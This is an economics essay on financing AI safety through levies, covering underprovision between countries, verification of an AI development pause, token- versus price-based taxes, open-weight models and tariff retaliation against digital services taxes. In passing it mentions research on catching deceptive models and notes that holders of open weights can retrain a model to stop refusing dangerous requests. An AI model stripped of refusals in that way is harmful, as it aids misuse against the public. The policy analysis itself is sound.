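Suppose all countries together spend S billion dollars on safety, and the world's benefit is 100 ln S billion dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of S then adds about $69 billion in benefit. One more dollar of spending adds 100/S dollars of benefit, so the efficient total is $100 billion, where the last dollar spent adds one dollar of benefit.

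The country with the largest stake receives 25 percent of the benefit. It gains 25/S from another dollar, so it stops spending when S reaches 25. A country with a 20 percent share would then gain only 80 cents from another dollar, so it spends nothing, and neither do countries with smaller shares. If the 20 percent country spent $10 billion anyway, the largest country would cut its own spending from $25 billion to $15 billion. This is the same replacement as with the testing agency, but between governments.

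If every government raises its money from compute and faces the $1.33 hurdle, the largest country stops increasing its spending when 25/S equals 1.33, at 18.75. Moving to an immobile tax base raises its spending to 25, which closes 6.25 of the 81.25 gap, or about 8 percent. The other 75 remains because most of the benefit goes abroad.

The change does better in terms of benefits, though, because the first dollars spent on safety do the most good. The extra $6.25 billion brings the world $28.8 billion in benefits, for a net gain of $22.5 billion. Spending the efficient amount would bring a net gain of about $86 billion, so the immobile base recovers roughly a quarter of what the world loses from underspending.

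These numbers only illustrate the argument, and the result depends heavily on how large the largest share is:

| Largest country's share of the benefit | Spending from compute taxes | Spending from an immobile base | Part of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $7.5 billion | $10 billion | 3 percent |
| 25 percent | $18.75 billion | $25 billion | 8 percent |
| 50 percent | $37.5 billion | $50 billion | 20 percent |

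Countries that set a budget together act like one country with their combined share of the benefit. If those with 25, 20 and 15 percent did so, they would spend $60 billion. That is a much bigger improvement than any country can make by changing what it taxes.

### The sum, the best effort or the weakest

The example assumes that a dollar of safety spending does the same good wherever a government spends it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some public goods depend on the best single effort and others on the weakest. Scott Barrett later applied the distinction to global problems. One country that can deflect an asteroid protects everybody, while smallpox remained a threat until the last country had eliminated it.

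In an example with four countries, each receives a quarter of the benefit, 100 ln S, where S can be defined as their total spending, the highest amount any of them spends, or the lowest.

| What protection depends on | Efficient spending | From compute taxes | From an immobile base | Part of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all efforts | $100 billion in total | $18.75 billion in total | $25 billion in total | 8 percent |
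| Best effort | $100 billion in one country | $18.75 billion in one country | $25 billion in one country | 8 percent |
| Weakest effort | $25 billion in each country | $18.75 billion in each country | $25 billion in each country | All of it |

When the weakest effort determines everyone's protection, no country can rely on the others, because one that spends less than the rest lowers the protection of all four, including its own. Each is willing to spend up to the efficient $25 billion if it expects the others to do the same. Only the hurdle then keeps them from spending that much, and an immobile tax base removes it. But the four could also get stuck at a lower amount, since none of them gains by spending more than the lowest spender among the others.

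The weakest-effort case looks much worse when countries benefit unequally. If three countries each receive 30 percent of the benefit and the fourth receives 10 percent, the fourth stops spending at $10 billion, and anything the others spend beyond that is wasted. At that point, one more dollar of spending in every country would bring each of the other three $3 in benefits. They would therefore gain even if they paid for the fourth country's extra dollar as well as their own. Some of the revenue from a levy in a rich country would therefore do the most good abroad.

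AI safety includes goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the best effort and on the weakest. Research is closest to the best-effort kind, since everyone can use the best published method for catching a deceptive model, though researchers also build on one another's work. Small national research grants may achieve little unless governments pool them. Protecting model files from theft depends more on the weakest effort, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. For the race between developers, Gan's main model uses the sum of efforts, while Polborn's uses the weakest effort.

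Even if countries funded research generously, that alone might not stop the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that when danger rises in proportion to a firm's lead over the safety threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the maximum pace of development. Firms still need a reason to expect restraint from each other, and so do governments.

### Getting other countries to pay

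One way to make governments count benefits abroad is to have them match each other's spending. Suppose each of the four equal countries promises to add a dollar whenever another does. A dollar from any one of them then buys four dollars of safety. That country receives a quarter of the benefit, which equals the full benefit of its own dollar, so it keeps spending until the total reaches the efficient $100 billion. Under full matching, the choice of tax base also matters less, because when governments raise compute taxes together, compute can't move to a country with lower taxes.

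The promise depends on reliable accounts, because each country has to check that its partners' spending is new and goes to safety. A partner can relabel ordinary AI research as safety work, just as a company can. Countries with unequal stakes also need unequal matching rates, which gives each a reason to understate its stake, as Ben had in the village below the dam.

To correct underprovision across borders, governments would have to agree on a minimum amount of safety spending. A common minimum levy rate would stop them from undercutting one another, which matters for a levy on compute but hardly for one on households' use of AI. Each government could still spend the revenue on whatever it liked.

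Even then a small country would prefer to stay out. Suppose a country receives 5 percent of the benefit and contributes $5 billion of the efficient $100 billion. Compared with a world that spends only $25 billion, joining brings it $6.9 billion in benefits, a net gain of $1.9 billion. If it stays out while the others spend their $95 billion, it gains $6.7 billion over the same baseline and pays nothing.

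The economist William Nordhaus proposed an answer to this problem for climate change in 2015. Countries that cut their emissions would form a club and put a tariff on imports from countries outside it. In the AI example, the small country would join only if staying out cost it a little under $5 billion a year. A charge on AI services alone could not impose that cost on a country that buys AI but sells none. The club would have to tax that country's other exports, as Nordhaus suggested for climate, and risk retaliation. Or it could withhold something useful, such as its testers' time, though not research it had already published.

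Catalini and colleagues propose a club of democracies with a different entry condition. Companies could sell to its members only if they met safety standards that outsiders can verify, and AI services without a certificate would face measures at a "digital border". This puts pressure on the countries that sell AI, which are the ones that matter most for the race. Catalini and colleagues prefer this approach to export controls on chips, which they think will stop working as developers learn to do more with less compute.

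Catalini and colleagues do not model the club, so they cannot say how large it would have to be or whether its members would keep to the standards. Verification would rely partly on cryptographic records of which version of a model produced an answer. These records can show that a company used the certified model, but certification is only as reliable as the tests behind it. The scheme would largely miss models kept for internal use, as the EU's rules do, and models that anyone can already download. Catalini and colleagues concede that the downloadable models could do significant harm.

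### Paying to verify a pause

According to Gan (2026), Barrett's work on environmental treaties shows that they succeed when their terms make it worthwhile for each country to join and comply. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan applies this test to a pause in AI development between two rival powers. Under the pause, both stop making their systems more capable, continue their safety research, and pay for inspections that might reveal cheating.

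In the main example, each country values the pause at 2.5 and an open race at 1.0. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If inspectors catch it in time, its rival also restarts and the cheater's payoff falls to 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to catch a secret program. The weaker country starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as it gets closer. Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a secret program that starts later runs faster. One that starts 12 months into the pause needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts at 24 months needs 5.7. Reaching the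 same 32 percent in less time takes more inspections. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race and will not spend more than that on inspections. In the example, the cost reaches that limit after 18.9 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | The pause never starts |
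| Restarting takes two months after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

The last row gives an unusual reason for safety spending. If the weaker country does as much safety research as the stronger one, the pause becomes safer and so more valuable to both, which makes them less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for inspections. The extra months remain as long as verifying the research adds less than about 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

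A levy does not make inspections cheaper for a country whose own residents pay it, but the revenue could fund research into cheaper inspection methods. Other countries could also contribute, since they too benefit when two powers stop racing. The tax base could matter as well, although Gan does not consider it. If every dollar for inspectors cost residents $1.33, that would have the same effect as raising the price of inspections by a third, and the pause in the example would last about 10 months instead of 19. Two large countries could avoid this extra cost just as well by paying the inspectors out of ordinary taxes on wages or purchases.

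Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Some of the model's omissions make a pause look easier to sustain. For example, it counts only the resources spent on inspections, while a real government may also fear what foreign inspectors will learn about its military. Racing also remains stable in the model, so the countries could fail to cooperate even when a pause would benefit both. When Gan uses the takeoff model's own assumption that a race is 80 percent likely to end in catastrophe, the threat to restart is not believable at first, because a country would rather let its rival cheat than join such a race. The pause then holds only between about month 6 and month 10, after safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable.

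Pauses are hardest to sustain between countries that are nearly equal. If the weaker country has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start. The two then never agree to a pause at the baseline cost of inspections, but they can at half that cost.

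## Collecting the levy and withstanding retaliation

A levy on AI use can be hard to collect. Users seldom emigrate to avoid a levy, but they can switch to AI that nobody bills them for, and the companies that do bill them may have no office in the country. Those companies' home government may also threaten to impose tariffs on the country's exports unless it drops the levy.

### Tokens, price or revenue

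A government can measure AI use by the number of tokens a model processes, the price customers pay, or the revenue a provider earns in the country. Tokens are convenient because developers already count them for billing, but a token is not a standard unit like a liter of gasoline. Each model has a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. The count also depends on the language of the text. Many models write rough work before they answer, in reasoning tokens that the customer never sees.

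Suppose a student asks two chatbots to summarize the same letter, once in English and once in Greek. Model A answers straight away and costs $10 per million tokens. Model B reasons first and costs $2 per million. All the figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tokens in English | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Visible tokens in Greek | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Hidden reasoning tokens in Greek | 0 | 9,000 |
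| Price of the Greek summary | 2 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Charge of $1 per million tokens, in Greek | 0.2 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Levy of 5 percent of the price, in Greek | 0.1 cents | 0.12 cents |

The per-token charge is 10 percent of the price for model A and 50 percent for model B, although the student pays nearly the same price for much the same summary. Exempting hidden tokens would cut model B's charge to 0.3 cents, but it would also reward developers for moving work into hidden tokens. Model A's developer could halve its charge by designing a tokenizer whose tokens each cover twice as much text.

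*Position* treats differences between languages as a real problem and proposes separate rates for them. It treats tokenizers as a smaller concern because it predicts that the tax would push developers toward efficient ones that save energy. It also defines the tax as a percentage of the bill, so at a 10 percent rate the tax on $1 of tokens would be 10 cents. This removes most of the distortion in the table.

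It also weakens one of the paper's arguments for taxing tokens instead of computation. If a developer learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation, a tax on computation falls by half, while a fixed charge per token stays the same. But a token tax set as a percentage of the bill would also fall if the developer passed the saving on to customers.

Price and revenue have gaps of their own:

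| Kind of use | Do tokens capture it? | Does the price paid? | Does the provider's revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid subscription | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free chatbot with advertising | Yes | No | Yes, if advertising counts |
| AI feature in an office software package | Yes | Only if the seller splits the price | Only if the seller splits its revenue |
| Developer's own tests | If the law includes them | No | No |

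Ramzanali lists token taxes and AI revenue taxes as separate options, and Casar's bill combines them. For paid services, price is easier to check than tokens or revenue, because the customer has an invoice and a bank has a record of the payment. Revenue is harder to divide between countries, especially when advertisers and users are in different ones. But a revenue tax also covers free chatbots, so a government might tax the price of subscriptions and the revenue from advertisements.

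### Cloud companies as inspectors

In *Position*, Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez propose that cloud companies, which rent out the data centers where many developers run their models, should check what the developers report. The cloud company would work through three kinds of check and then tell the government how much tax the developer owes:

1. It counts tokens from outside, without seeing how the model works. Cloud companies already record how much compute a customer uses and whether it goes to training or to serving users. They would also have to log tokens, while keeping conversations private, and compare the total with the developer's figure.
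2. If the count fails, the developer pays a standard rate, based on the average number of tokens that its type of model uses for a request. Norway taxes oil in a similar way, using a standard price in place of the one a company reports.
3. If the standard rate fails too, outside auditors inspect how the model generates its text. This is the last resort because developers would have to reveal trade secrets.

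The three researchers call outside counts and standard rates unsolved problems. They say the scheme would require inspections for now, so tax offices would have to start with a measure intended as a last resort.

Outside counts are difficult because a dishonest developer can mislead the cloud company in several ways. It can choose among several valid ways of splitting a text into tokens and report the smallest count. It can also run a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, or leave out the hidden reasoning. *Position* suggests research on watermarks (patterns in a text that show which model wrote it), on ways to estimate hidden reasoning from a question and its answer, and on secure areas of chips that certify what has run on them.

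A standard rate limits underreporting but does not end it. If the standard is 3,000 tokens per request, a developer whose model uses 12,000 can report 3,000 and pay a quarter of what it owes. A developer whose model uses 1,000 pays three times what it owes if it cannot prove the lower figure. Officials also have to know which model answered the request, which nobody can yet verify reliably from outside either.

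The cloud company is a useful check on the developer only if the two are independent. Google is both a cloud company and a developer. *Position* would put the same duties on a combined company like this, which would then be inspecting itself.

A levy on price needs little of this. The tax office can compare the developer's declared sales with invoices and payments, as it does for other sellers, and a developer that inflates its token counts to overcharge customers would owe more tax. Token counts matter mainly for a fixed charge per token, or for taxing use that has no price. *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, Irwin's abstract for an INET Oxford seminar in October 2026, still describes many technical, economic and legal questions about such taxes as unanswered.

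### AI that nobody sells

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough suitable chips can use these weights to run the model. A company that does so on its own hardware buys no tokens, so it receives no invoice and no cloud company can check its use. If every developer kept its weights secret, only developers could run models this way.

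Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for AI services and would have to spend $1.04 million to run an open model of similar quality itself. A 5 percent levy would raise its bill to $1.05 million, so the company would run its own model. The treasury would collect nothing, and the company would spend $40,000 more than it did without the levy. At 3 percent, it would keep buying the service. The closer open models come to paid ones in quality and cost, the lower the levy has to be to keep companies from switching.

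*Position* calls this a core issue for its scheme. It proposes research on an international register of advanced chips and on secure chip functions that would show how a company uses its chips. A register might reveal a large private data center, but not a small model on a laptop.

The problem is smaller if businesses are exempt, as *Position* proposes. A company that sorts its invoices with its own model then avoids no levy, because it would not have owed any on a purchased model either. If it sells a chatbot to the public, the levy applies to what the public pays, regardless of who trained the model or owns the chips. Only households that run models on their own hardware avoid the levy. But exempting businesses leaves much less to tax, so a government has to choose between a narrow base that is fairly secure and a broad one that businesses can avoid by running their own models.

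The leak also matters for safety. A developer that sells access to a model can look for misuse and cut off customers. It can do neither once a customer has the weights, and the customer can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A levy that applies only to AI that someone sells therefore makes less supervised AI relatively cheaper. At a rate of a few percent this effect is probably small, but it reduces safety.

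### How VAT finds the customer

Many countries already collect consumption tax from foreign companies that sell digital services. In the EU, VAT on a household's online subscription is due in the customer's country, at that country's rate, even if the seller is in California. The seller works out where the customer lives from evidence such as the billing address, the bank's location and the IP address, and generally needs two pieces that agree.

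A foreign seller can register in just one of the 27 EU countries and file a single return there every quarter, and that country passes the others their share of the tax. When a customer buys through an app store, the store usually owes the tax instead of the app's developer. Businesses that buy from abroad declare the tax themselves and normally deduct it on the same return.

Chatbot subscriptions already go through this system. If the student in Greece pays $20 a month before tax, the provider adds Greek VAT at 24 percent, or $4.80. A 5 percent levy would add $1 to a return the provider already files. The student could avoid the levy by using a foreign address and a foreign bank card, but could already avoid almost five times as much in VAT the same way.

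Intermediaries could also collect an AI levy, as some already collect VAT. The Legal 500's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that Britain is extending the duty of online marketplaces to collect VAT for the businesses that sell through them. App stores and cloud companies could do the same for small AI developers, so the tax office would not have to collect from thousands of them directly.

Other parts carry over less well. VAT applies to the whole price of an office software package, but a special levy requires someone to decide how much of that price is for AI, and sellers will want to attribute as little of it as possible to AI. If businesses are exempt, some people will use a business account at home. And a foreign provider with no office and few customers in Greece can ignore the Greek tax office, though the largest developers have too much to lose.

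### The record of digital services taxes

VAT shows that governments can identify where customers are. Digital services taxes are the nearest precedent for singling out large technology companies. Law firms describe the British and French taxes in West (2026), in *Trump Tariff Tracker*, and in Mondaq's *If Countries Dish Out More DSTs, Section 899 Could Be Back*. The Irish Times' *António Costa revives EU digital tax proposal in bid to reach agreement* (2026) gives the terms of an EU-wide tax now under discussion.

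| Tax | Rate | Revenue it covers | Companies it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2 percent | Search engines, social media and online marketplaces | Large companies with British users |
| France | 3 percent | Targeted advertising and other digital interface services | Over €750 million in digital revenue worldwide and €25 million in France |
| EU (proposed) | 3 percent | Online advertising, digital marketplaces and sales of user data | Over €750 million in turnover worldwide and €50 million in digital revenue in the EU |

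Italy, Spain and Austria have similar taxes. As described, none of the three taxes in the table would cover a chatbot subscription, though the French tax and the EU proposal might cover advertisements in a free chatbot. In a September 2026 open letter, Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), campaign groups asked the British government to extend its tax to AI companies.

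Digital services taxes raise modest sums. American companies pay an estimated $2.96 billion a year in them, according to Townhall's *Brussels’ Spending Ambitions Are No Excuse to Tax American Innovation* (2026), an opinion article against the EU plan. The European Commission has estimated that a 3 percent tax across the EU would raise about €5 billion a year.

Evidence on who bears these taxes is thin. Townhall notes that after Britain introduced its tax in 2020, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers and Google added a 2 percent surcharge to advertisements shown in Britain. This suggests that customers pay much of the tax. But advertisers bid for many of Google's advertisements, and they may bid less to offset the surcharge, in which case Google would bear part of the tax.

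Another complaint in the article is that the tax makes American companies finance European budgets. That complaint weakens as European customers pay a larger share of the tax. Adding an AI levy to customers' bills as a surcharge would fit its purpose, since a levy on use is supposed to work like a tax on consumption. But a country hoping to gain at the expense of foreign developers would then gain little.

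### Tariff threats, from Canada to Brussels

Canada gave way before it had collected anything from its 3 percent tax. Companies were due to make the first payments on June 30, 2025, for revenue going back to 2022. On June 27 President Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax, and two days later the Canadian government announced that it would drop it. The United States also got countries without such a tax, including Argentina and Switzerland, to promise in writing not to introduce one, Mondaq reports.

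Britain has been under pressure for longer. Its May 2025 trade agreement with the United States left its digital tax in place, but in April 2026 Trump threatened a "big tariff" unless Britain dropped the tax, according to West. In June he threatened a 100 percent tariff on every country with such a tax. The EU had ratified a trade deal with the United States the day before, and it did not back down (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). In August the administration said the threat was "not a bluff", and Britain signaled that it might reconsider its tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*).

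On November 21 António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed the EU-wide tax to help fund the EU's 2028–2034 budget. The plan doesn't reserve any of the money for AI safety. The US State Department objected, and 11 trade associations warned of retaliation (TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*). After a summit on November 26, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the tax had "broad support" (The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026)).

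The levy has support, but a new EU tax needs the consent of all 27 members. Ireland and Malta opposed it at the summit, Sweden objects to new EU taxes on principle, and Germany was open to it, according to Chapman's *'Tide is turning': EU leaders call Trump's bluff*. Diplomats quoted there were less afraid of Washington than before, partly because Trump's party had lost the midterm elections. EU leaders plan to return to the budget on December 17 and 18. Even if they agree, EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026) puts the negotiations on the tax law itself in 2027.

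American threats have also become slower to carry out. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency law. The administration now relies on a trade law that requires an investigation, public comments and a hearing, as Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* explains. On November 25 the administration used that law to propose tariffs of up to 15 percent on EU goods. The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* adds that the rate could rise to 20 percent if Washington finds the EU's trade commitments unsatisfactory. The stated reason for the proposed tariffs is excess factory capacity, not digital taxes, but they give the United States another way to pressure the EU while the tax is under discussion.

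### What a threat costs

A tariff threat can outweigh a levy even if the United States probably won't carry it out. The country whose 5 percent levy on AI raises $100 million a year might also sell $20 billion of goods a year to the United States. If the United States imposed a 10 percent tariff and the country's exporters absorbed half of it, they would lose about $1 billion a year. A 2 percent chance of that tariff has an expected cost of $20 million a year, or 20 cents for each dollar the levy raises. A 3.3 percent chance has an expected cost of 33 cents per dollar, as much as tax competition added in the compute example.

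The risk of retaliation comes from having a levy at all, so it does not grow in proportion to the rate. A very low levy could therefore be the worst choice for a country that fears retaliation, since it would take the risk for almost no revenue. A higher rate raises more revenue for the same risk, unless it also makes the United States more likely to retaliate.

### Equal treatment and larger coalitions

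The United States objects to the design of digital services taxes as well as their cost. High revenue thresholds and narrow definitions expose American companies and spare smaller local ones. In 2021 the US trade representative's office found the Austrian, Spanish and British taxes discriminatory on grounds like these. A levy charged at one rate on every AI service sold in a country, from the first dollar, would be harder to attack in this way, because the French developer Mistral would pay the same percentage as OpenAI.

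*Position* would give up part of this advantage by exempting AI companies below a revenue threshold to protect small local firms. The single VAT return makes this exemption less necessary, because even small sellers can file it.

A levy that treats domestic and foreign companies equally could still provoke retaliation. Even under neutral rules, most of the money would come from American companies, because they sell most of the leading models. In 2025 Trump complained about VAT too, although it applies equally to domestic and foreign sellers. European countries kept their VAT, which raises far too much money for them to give up, but a new AI levy would raise much less and be easier to abandon. The strongest protection might be for Congress to pass a token tax of its own, because Washington could then hardly call a foreign one discriminatory.

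*Position* relies on a coalition, and points out that the EU passed its privacy law and the AI Act despite American opposition. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the EU can adopt laws of that kind without unanimity, whereas a tax needs the consent of every member government and can be blocked by a single reluctant one, such as Ireland's. EU law allows nine or more members to go ahead without the others, but a group of 11 that began work on a financial transactions tax in 2013 never brought it into force.

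A larger coalition also would not reduce the damage if the tariffs came. Ten countries like the one in the example would raise ten times the revenue and have ten times the exports at risk. But the tariffs would be less likely, because American buyers would face higher prices on ten times as many goods, and American exporters might face tariffs in return. Canada, which sells most of its exports to the United States, dropped its tax within days of the threat. The EU has so far kept negotiating over a new one. These two cases are consistent with size making the difference, but they can't prove it.

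### How immobile the base is in practice

Household use is nearly as immobile as the tax base in the theory, but business use can escape the levy more easily. In the earlier example, a one percent rise in the levy drove 0.1 percent of business use abroad, and raising a dollar of revenue cost residents $1.08. Suppose the same rise also leads companies to replace another 0.2 percent of business use with models they run themselves. Business use is three-quarters of the total, so ε becomes 0.225 and the cost rises to $1.29, almost as much as the $1.33 for a tax on compute. The extra cost comes from ordinary waste rather than tax competition, but residents still pay it.

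A 2 percent chance of the tariff adds 20 cents, which would make the levy more expensive than the compute tax it was meant to replace. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how many companies would run their own models to avoid a levy. The levy keeps most of its advantage if the rate is low, there is little self-hosting and there is no serious threat of tariffs. A small country that depends on American buyers has less reason to count on that advantage, and could fund a testing agency more safely from its VAT.
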